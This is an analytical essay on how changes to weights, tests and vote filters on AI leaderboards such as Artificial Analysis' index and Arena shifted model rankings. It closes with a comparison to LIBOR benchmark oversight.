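The gap between two models on a composite index is the sum of their differences on each test, multiplied by the weights:

gap = (weight₁ × difference₁) + (weight₂ × difference₂) + … + (weightₙ × differenceₙ)

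When the evaluator keeps a test but changes its weight and its grading, the test's contribution to the gap changes by

(new weight − old weight) × old difference + new weight × (new difference − old difference)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of the new weight, and the part after it is the effect of the regrading. Adding a test adds its new weight times the new difference, and removing a test subtracts its old weight times the old difference.

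The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on a test that has 20% of the weight in an index. The evaluator cuts the weight to 10% and regrades the test, which widens A's lead on it to 15 points. The test's contribution to A's lead on the index rises from 1 point to 1.5. Under the formula, the lower weight reduces A's lead by 0.5 points and the regrading increases it by 1.0. If the regrading comes first, it increases the lead by 2.0 points and the lower weight then reduces it by 1.5. Both orders give the same total, and neither is more correct. An evaluator can publish the average of the two, here −1.0 for the weight and +1.5 for the regrading.

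### Where Astra's lead over Sol came from

Most of the tests give percentages, but two give Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons: AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. On September 3 the formula for GDPval-AA was the one that Artificial Analysis now uses for AA-Briefcase, (rating − 500) / 2,000, and the calculation below assumes that it applied to both tests in September. The 500 cancels out when one model's result is subtracted from the other's, so Astra's lead of about 90 rating points on AA-Briefcase counts as 90 / 2,000, or 4.5 percentage points. (With a divisor of 1,000, AA-Briefcase would add 1.35 points to Astra's lead instead of 0.68.)

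The old weights are those listed for version 4.1 in Artificial Analysis (2026). The August patch did not change them. For the three tests that appear in both versions, the table uses only the September 9 results.

| Test | Old weight | New weight | Astra's lead on the test | Adds to old gap | Adds to new gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 4% | 5% | 41 | 1.64 | 2.05 | +0.41 |
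| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | −2.25 | −0.45 | −0.23 | +0.22 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 10% | 19 | – | 1.90 | +1.90 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 4.5 | – | 0.68 | +0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5% | 9 | – | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 4 | – | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| All other tests, by subtraction | 68% | 35% | | −1.51 | 0.35 | +1.86 |
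| **Reported gap** | | | | **0** | **6** | **+6** |

The seven listed results add up to 5.65 points, close to the reported lead of 6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives rounded index scores, 53 for Astra and 47 for Sol, so the true lead could be anything from 5 to 7. The other four tests in version 4.3 must roughly cancel out.

Astra's largest single advantage was its lower hallucination rate, which was unrelated to the new tests. Its rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%, a difference worth 1.64 points under the old rules. The two models were still level, so Astra must have lost about as much elsewhere.

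Reweighting the tests that stayed accounts for about 0.7 points of the six-point change. The new tests account for about 3.4 points, more than half of them from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The remaining 1.9 points came from the tests that left the index and from the tests in the "other" row that stayed.

The most likely source of that remainder is τ³-Banking, a simulation of bank customer support that made up 14% of the index. People discussing the launch online noticed that Astra scored 51 on the site's separate Agentic Index, compared with Sol's 58. If that index combined GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, the two tests then in the "Agents" category, Astra was 12 to 14 points behind Sol on τ³-Banking. At a weight of 14%, that gap would have lowered Astra's main index score by 1.6 to 1.9 points relative to Sol's. Version 4.2 cut the test's weight to 5%, and version 4.3 removed the test.

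That estimate relies on figures from forum users, and because of rounding, the whole change could be anywhere from 4 to 8 points. The stages also affect how the loss of τ³-Banking is classified. It counts as the removal of a test in a direct comparison of versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, but most of it counts as a change of weight when the comparison goes through version 4.2.

The step from 4.2 to 4.3 is easier to interpret because the weights did not change, so changes to the tests produced all of the increase in Astra's lead from 4 points to 6. Artificial Analysis listed two test replacements in its announcement. The version history on its site also lists a change to how models receive page images in GDP.pdf. Astra's result on that test fell from 33.2% to 31% and Sol's from 28.2% to 27%, probably because of this change. These drops narrowed the gap between their index scores by only about 0.1 points,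 but they lowered Astra's score by about 0.2.

### Version 5 and the open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that its developer lets anyone download. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Under version 5, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Four tests account for almost all of the new gap.

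| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Adds to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.70 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |

Together, the four add at least 11.15 points, although they make up only half the index's weight. Version 5 introduced or revised all of them. On the other half of the index, the two models score nearly the same, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

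Version 5 raised the share of the index with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, but the gap is widest on two public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. The gap is therefore weak evidence that developers of open-weight models had trained for the old public tests and that the private ones revealed this. A new public test can work like a private one for a while, because developers have had little time to train for it, but HLE-Diamond consists of cleaned-up questions from an older public test. It also includes 272 questions with images among its 1,000, whereas the test it replaced in the index had none. Text-only models have to answer these from the text alone, so this change lowers their scores whatever their developers trained them on.

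The 12-point figure also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as eligible, although Moonshot AI had not yet released it for download on October 27. The best models that people could download then had 32 points, 26 behind the leader.

Comparing the same two models before and after avoids this problem. Under version 4.3, Astra scored 53 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 44. Under version 5, Astra scored 57 and GLM-5.3 scored 32, so the gap grew from 9 points to 25. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 9 points in early September. It narrowed to 3 under the old rules, presumably because of newer models, before the new rules widened it. Someone who compared only the headlines from the start of September and the end of October would have seen a small increase, from 9 to 12.

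### The same model at different settings

A rule change can also alter how settings of a single model compare. The version 4.1.1 scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, the version 4.3 scores from the comparison with Sol, and the version 5.0.1 scores from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Astra's effort setting | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
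|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| Extra high | 61 | 53 | 55 |
| High | 60 | 51 | 55 |
| Medium (default) | 59 | 50 | 52 |
| Low | 57 | 46 | 43 |

The difference between the highest and lowest settings grew from 4 points to 14. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in other models. For example, the range for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20 between versions 4.3 and 5. Headline scores use the max setting, so they have become a worse guide to what a customer gets by default. Astra's default setting scored 2 points below its headline score in early September and 5 points below in November. Any before-and-after comparison has to use the same setting both times.

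### The dispute over the timing

Version 4.2 came out one day after a result that many users thought was wrong, and it moved that result in the direction they expected.

Artificial Analysis said it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months. It said it had held updates back to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided to release some of them at once because models were advancing quickly. When it announced version 4.3, it wrote that each change "stands on its own merits".

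Critics in online discussions concluded instead that the evaluator had rushed out new rules to get a more believable answer. Their reason was that the index had placed Astra level with Sol and below Opus 5, which contradicted other benchmarks and their own experience. Some agreed that the new version was better and objected only to changing the rules after seeing the result. One suggested that the evaluator commit to a fixed update schedule.

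There is good evidence that some of the preparation came before Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported AA-Briefcase results in July. By September 3, the site had AA-Briefcase ratings for 94 models and also listed AutomationBench-AA. AA-Briefcase would also have been an odd choice for an evaluator that wanted to help OpenAI, because two Anthropic models led it and it received the largest weight of any new test.

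The claim about stability during launches is harder to accept because the update came out the day after a launch. The evaluator may also have known Astra's score for some time, since it had tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI before release.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench at the top. Three of these five tests entered the index within eight weeks. This is weak evidence that Artificial Analysis followed OpenAI's preferences, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 was a newer edition of a test the index already used, and both companies had reason to prefer recent, difficult tests.

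An outside measure suggests that the new rules ranked Astra more accurately. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Version 4.3 placed Astra six points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1, which is closer to Epoch's order than version 4.1.1 was. Epoch's separate index for software engineering put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, by 167 to 164, so which model is better depends on what a user needs it for.

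None of this shows why Artificial Analysis acted on September 4, because an evaluator can adopt a better rule for a bad reason. The critics' charge depends on whether version 4.2 would have appeared that day if Astra had scored 66, which can't be determined from scores. A draft of the new weights dated August would be strong evidence in the evaluator's favor, and internal messages about Astra's score might support either side. The release date alone is weak evidence, because major launches were so frequent in 2026 that almost any update would have come soon after one. For example, version 4.1 appeared a week after Claude Fable 5 and left it in first place.

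The critics have a point even if the evaluator acted in good faith. Every test has faults, so an evaluator that re-examines its tests only when a result looks wrong will usually find something to fix, but it will miss the faults behind results that looked right. If this continues long enough, the ranking will drift towards what people already believed and will rarely preserve unexpected results, which are the most useful thing a ranking can produce.

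### Varying the weights

An evaluator could reasonably have chosen slightly different weights, so a lead that depends on the exact ones is fragile. Moving weight from one test to another changes the gap by

weight moved × (lead on the test that gains weight − lead on the test that loses it)

Under version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 58 to 57. It is 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 5% of the total weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science cuts its lead by 5% × (4 + 4), or 0.4 points. A lead of exactly one point would disappear after a move of 12.5%. But the published scores are rounded, so the true lead could be anywhere between 0 and 2 points, and only someone with the unrounded scores can tell whether the 5% move would reverse the order.

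Astra's lead over Sol under version 4.3 is much more robust. Without the hallucination component, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the lead is (6 − 2.05) / 0.95, or about 4.2 points. Without Terminal-Bench 4.0, it is about 4.6 points.

To check a whole ranking, the evaluator can draw several thousand sets of weights, each within a chosen distance of the official ones, and report how often each model comes first. The evaluator should also recompute the ranking with each test left out in turn. The September changes had more to do with which tests were included than with the weights on the tests that stayed, so varying the weights alone would have missed much of the problem.

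### Comparing the gap with the measurement error

Some of Astra's gain may have been luck with the questions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its result is at most about

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 6.1 percentage points for Astra, which passed 59%, and 6.0 for Sol, which passed 40%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.1² + 6.0²), or about 8.5 points, and the 95% margin is about 17 points either way. Astra's 19-point lead is only just outside that margin. At a weight of 10%, the margin amounts to 1.7 points on the index. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and some tasks are hard for every model.

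Users discussing version 4.2 quoted a much smaller figure from the evaluator's site, a 95% margin of less than ±1% for the whole index, based on repeated runs of certain models. Repeated runs measure how much a model's results vary on the same questions, so this margin excludes the effect of which questions happen to be in the test. That effect changes whenever the evaluator replaces the questions.

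Even the smaller figure casts doubt on narrow leads. If each score has a margin of error of one point, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 1.4, which is more than the one point between Opus 5.5 and Astra. Small changes in a gap call for the same caution. In late September, Artificial Analysis put the newly launched GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra, compared with two points below under version 5. Rounding alone could produce that difference.

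### A short procedure

An evaluator can do all of this at modest cost when it announces a rule change. Running Astra through version 4.1.1 cost $3,013, and models already on the list have their old scores. Outsiders can repeat most of the arithmetic from published results, but they cannot rerun tests that use private questions.

1. Score the same models, with the same versions and effort settings, under the old and new rules on the same day. Publish both sets of scores to at least one decimal place.
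2. List every model whose rank changed and every pair that swapped places. For the largest changes, state how much came from weights, regrading, added tests and removed tests.
3. Vary the weights and leave out each test in turn. Report how often each model comes first.
4. Calculate the margin of error for each gap from both the repeated runs and the number of questions, and show models as tied when the gap is smaller than the margin.

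## Setting and changing the rules of a voting leaderboard

Arena's voters bring their own prompts, so it has no tests to replace or reweight. Its rules determine which models may enter, how often each one appears, which votes count and how votes become ranks. Outsiders can check only part of this because Arena publishes its code but only a fraction of its votes. Much of the public evidence comes from a 2025 paper criticizing Arena and from Arena's reply.

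### Who may enter, and the Llama 4 case

Arena lists a model if anyone can download it, or can use it through a public programming interface or a public service such as ChatGPT. As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows a score to appear shortly before release. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena takes it off the list until it has tested the right one.

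Under the current requirement for identical models, Arena would remove an entry like Meta's for Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta launched the model as a free download and advertised an Arena score of 1417. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in the announcement's small print, which Willison reproduced. Meta had customized this version to win votes, and it ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder also warned that the differences in score between models were often marginal.

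### Private testing and picking the best of many

Developers can also test unreleased models under invented names. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, gives the developer the result privately and takes the model off the site, unless the developer withdraws it first. Once Arena starts testing a released model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this arrangement favors a few large companies. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors. They collected records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons) and 14,300 entries from past leaderboards, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Because Arena leaves private tests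 out of the data it releases, they also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon in 5,864 battles. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. It identified models by their answers about who made them, which are imperfect evidence. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 were identified from no more than four answers each. Meta was also about to launch Llama 4, so its count was probably a peak. Still, Arena did not dispute the number in its reply.

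A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best score will usually publish a lucky one, even if the variants are all equally good. Each score is the model's true strength plus a random error, because the number of votes is limited. On average, the best of three scores lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten about 1.5 and the best of 27 about 2.0. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, the standard deviation of the error on Arena's scale is roughly

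347 / √(number of votes)

This gives 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and 11 points for 1,000.

| Variants tested | Expected gain, equal variants, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, equal variants, 3,000 votes each | Expected gain, unequal variants, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 |

In the last column, the variants' true strengths also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example. The gain is larger, and about 91% of it is real (20² / (20² + 6.3²)). Of the 42 points gained by picking the best of 27 variants, about 38 reflect voters' real preference for that model and about 4 are luck.

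Singh and colleagues' best-known figure is much higher, a gain of about 100 points from choosing the best of ten variants in a simulation. That would require the variants' true strengths to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread of strengths the critics chose. The objection is correct, and the 100-point figure should not be used as an estimate of what happened on Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from 50 tests at about 11 points with 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 for 50 equally good variants, so the two sides hardly disagree about how much luck adds to the score.

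Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 they entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error were around 20 points or more on each score, so a 17-point gap was ordinary chance. That is true, but a developer that may keep the better of two scores benefits from such chance differences. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the margins were similar, this 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

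LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer to the charge of inflated scores if the developer releases the winning version, but not to the complaint about fairness. A developer that enters a single version has to choose it without knowing what voters prefer, and can finish behind a competitor that tests several versions, even if the competitor's models are slightly weaker on average.

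LMArena and its critics also disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity. LMArena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to all developers, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy was unclear. Arena has since added that statement, so any developer can now learn of the option. It has not adopted the limit that critics proposed, for example three variants at a time, and developers still don't have to publish the scores of variants they drop.

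LMArena changed how it labels scores on September 18, 2025. Any model it tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes", a number the policy doesn't specify. This rule is broader than LMArena's first plan, which was to mark a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. If the private votes still count toward the score, fresh votes only slowly reduce the bias from lucky results. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones, three-fifths of the bias remains, or about 8 of the 13 points gained by picking the best of 27 models. LMArena could remove all of it by ranking released models only on votes cast after release.

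### How often each model appears

Arena chooses which two models a visitor compares in each battle. Its current policy usually gives released models an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience. The policy allows up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model.

An AI model that appears more often gets a more precise score, because four times as many votes halve the standard error. Appearing more often does not raise its score if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters well.

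Singh and colleagues found that some companies' models were shown much more often than others'. On their busiest days, the most-shown models from OpenAI and Google each appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. These are single-day figures from samples of 100 to 200 battles, and the two highest belonged to GPT-4.5, which had just launched, and an unreleased Google model. Arena gave new models extra exposure, which explains some of the gap. But OLMo 2 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, was also new in March 2025 and appeared in only 3.3% of battles. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer it.

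Exposure also gives developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends there, while others could request only 20% of the battles involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licenses received 8.9%. LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models, and that the correct share was 40.9%. The two categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

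To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used a language model to judge the answers.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
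| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, did not improve. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment does not directly measure Arena scores. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's ranking, but that correlation was found in models trained in the usual ways and might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data gives a model an advantage, but does not measure that advantage. Repeated prompts would add to any such advantage, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received through Arena appeared again word for word in January.

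### Retiring old models

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. The two groups must share at least nine models, because they add up to 252. If both kinds of removal are counted, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a modest difference.

A retired model keeps its old results, which can distort the ranking if people later ask for different things. Prompts on Arena have changed a great deal, with the share in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models on two kinds of task, with mostly the first kind in the first 1,000 battles and mostly the second in the rest. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When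 D was retired halfway through, D and one other model ranked too low and the remaining two too high. These win rates are extreme, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

The complaint about secrecy is settled. LMArena agreed to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

### Which votes count, and for how much

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* starts in July 2025 and records most changes to the filters that discard votes.

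| Date | Change | Effect that Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Limits the votes on frequently repeated prompts and tightens the filter for prompts that ask a model who it is | About 10% of votes dropped as repeats and under 4% as identity questions |
| September 2 and 8, 2025 | Drops misplaced requests for images, first from the vision leaderboard and then from the text one | None given |
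| September 17, 2025 | Drops votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns | None given |
| October 4, 2025 | Drops battles between a model and itself | Very rare |
| January 13, 2026 | Applies the filters more consistently to all votes | Minimal changes in rank, with larger swings in score where votes are few |
| May 12, 2026 | Adds votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles | More votes, and a larger share of long, hard and coding prompts |
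| July 12, 2026 | Counts only votes since July 1 for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards | None given |

The filter for repeated prompts affects models that do unusually well on popular prompts. Suppose 10% of a model's battles use a well-known riddle, on which it wins 90% of the time, and it wins half of its other battles. It wins 54% overall, which puts it 28 points above opponents of average strength. This lead would disappear if Arena discarded all the riddle battles, but Arena keeps a limited number of votes on each repeated prompt.

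The July 2026 change applied to a single model, and Arena did not explain it in the changelog. Such a rule may be justified, for instance if the developer has altered the model, but readers can't judge that without knowing the reason.

Arena also decides how much each remaining vote counts. Since July 23, 2025, it has given less weight to common types of battle and more to rare ones. Suppose a model wins 70% of 900 battles against one opponent and 50% of 100 battles against another of equal strength. Its win rate is 68% if every vote counts equally and 60% if the two pairings count equally. The second figure depends less on Arena's choice of pairings, but half its weight comes from only 100 votes, so its standard error is 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. Arena also found wider margins of error and more ties between models on the real leaderboard.

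### Adjusting for answer style

Voters tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, and a developer can make answers longer without making them more accurate. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a method that tries to separate this preference from the quality of the content. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA − γ₁z₁ − γ₂z₂ − γ₃z₃ − γ₄z₄))

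As before, ξA and ξB are the models' strengths. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. It starts from

(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

and LMSYS then rescales it so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The computer estimates the γs and the models' strengths together from the same votes, so the strengths no longer include whatever the style terms explain.

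Length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the rescaled measure should win 56% of the time, as often as a model with a 43-point lead would. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain more lists.

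| Model | All prompts: rank before → after | Hard prompts: rank before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

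Both columns of ranks use the same votes, and tied models share a place. Over all prompts, Grok-2 mini fell 12 places, Claude 3 Opus rose six, and the top model did not move. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Opus from 16th to eighth, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th.

LMSYS acknowledged that the adjustment may remove some real quality. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step will write a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, the formula may attribute part of that preference to length. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Until someone does, neither ranking is simply correct. The unadjusted ranking better shows which answers people like, while the adjusted one is probably a better guide to their content.

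Style control began as an optional view and became the default between August 2024 and mid-July 2025. The changelog has no entry for the switch, so the switch must have happened before the log began. On August 26, 2025, Arena made an exception for its new search leaderboard, which used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. According to the tracking site LLM Reference, style control was still the default for text in late October 2026. Anyone who quotes or bets on an Arena rank needs to specify which version they mean.

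Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. When it began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### Showing ties

By early January 2026, LMArena had announced a switch from shared ranks to unique ranks with rank spreads. A rank spread gives a model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest.

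| Model | Score | Rank under the old display | Rank now | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 6 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1495 ± 6 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1485 ± 6 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |

B no longer shares first place. The spreads are cautious. B and C are 10 points apart, and if their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points, so a direct comparison would put B ahead of C. Their spreads still overlap because their intervals do.

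Arena called this an update to its ranking methodology. It says its changelog has recorded all such updates since July 2025, but the changelog has no entry for this one. A reader who relied on the changelog alone would have missed a change to the ranks of many tied models.

### Rankings without votes

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks with tools. It relies largely on signals from sessions, such as whether users download the result or have to correct the model. Redefining a signal is much like replacing a test in a composite index.

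One signal, Steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 15, while another makes four in 100 and fixes two. The first scores 75% and the second 50%, although the second needed far less correction. On September 30, 2026, Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so a model also earns credit for getting things right the first time. On October 12, it made a similar change to its measure of command-line errors and reported that many models had shifted.

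Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the changelog that runs to December 3, 2026, lists two more changes. On November 17, Arena revised its Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorized actions. Language models from several companies now review each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them agree. Measured failure rates rose for most models, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The next day, Arena began measuring Agent Arena scores against a fixed set of established models. Before that, a model's score could fall just because stronger competitors had joined and raised the average.

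## Setting up independent oversight of the rules

People dispute why Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch, and no public record could settle the question. Financial regulators faced a similar lack of evidence after banks manipulated LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. The rules they wrote in response are the most detailed model for overseeing an organisation that publishes an influential number.

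### How banks moved LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages and company loans, and traders used it in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow. LIBOR was the average of these estimates after the highest and lowest quarters were discarded. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, ran the benchmark.

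Banks could submit a rate without having borrowed at it, so outsiders could rarely prove an answer false. A single bank could also move the average, even though the method discarded the extremes. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight answers run from 3.05% to 3.12% and average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the method discards that answer, but 3.04% enters the middle eight and the average falls to 3.075%. On $10 billion of swaps with quarterly payments, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 a quarter.

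American and British investigators found that traders at Barclays had asked the colleagues who submitted its rates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' contracts. During the financial crisis, managers also told submitters to keep the rates low, because a high rate would have suggested that the bank was in trouble. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) puts the fines on three banks between June 2012 and February 2013 at more than $2.6 billion.

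Barclays' wish to look healthy is the closer parallel to a developer's motive in AI rankings, since a good score mainly brings publicity. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, also warned about "selective" submissions, in which a participant chooses which data to submit. A developer that tests 27 variants on Arena and publishes the best score does much the same, although Arena's rules allow it.

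The parallel is weaker for rule changes. The banks supplied false data to a fixed formula, whereas the dispute over Astra was about the evaluator's freedom to change the formula. The regulators' response covered both problems.

### What the financial rules require

IOSCO recommends 19 practices for "administrators", the organisations that define and publish benchmarks. It cannot enforce them, but in 2016 the European Union made many of them law in its Benchmarks Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/1011*).

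The administrator is accountable for the whole benchmark, even if it hires others to collect data or do the calculations. It must publish its method, including how it uses judgement. An oversight committee, or an equivalent arrangement, reviews that method at least once a year, according to *Article 5 Oversight function requirements* from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The committee can also ask the administrator to consult users about a change, but its listed duties do not include a veto over the method.

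| Subject | IOSCO Principles | EU Benchmarks Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes need a procedure | Those the administrator's published definition treats as "material" | Same |
| Notice | Advance notice, with enough time to analyse the change and comment; no fixed number of days | Same |
| Comments | Administrator makes summaries of comments and its replies available, except where a commenter asks for confidentiality | Administrator makes the comments and its replies available, with the same exception |
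| Separation from other business | Separate reporting lines where appropriate | Operational separation from any business that may create a conflict |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Material conflicts | All existing or potential conflicts |
| Conflicts from ownership or other business | Independent oversight by a balanced group of interested parties | Regulator may require such oversight, or order the administrator to end the conflicting activity or stop publishing |
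| Staff pay | No reward for the benchmark's level | No pay or performance review that creates a conflict |

The record-keeping rules are the most relevant to the Astra dispute. An administrator in the EU must keep records for at least five years, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. These include the input data, the method, the reasons for any use of judgement and the names of the staff who determined the benchmark. With comparable records, an auditor could check whether Artificial Analysis drafted version 4.2 before its staff first saw Astra's score.

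Users and other interested parties can complain about a particular result or a proposed change, and someone who had no part in the decision has to investigate and reply within a reasonable time. The Benchmarks Regulation requires a yearly external audit only for "critical" benchmarks, such as those used in at least €500 billion of financial products, and lets other administrators use an internal reviewer. IOSCO also accepts internal auditors, but recommends an external one where conflicts of interest are serious enough.

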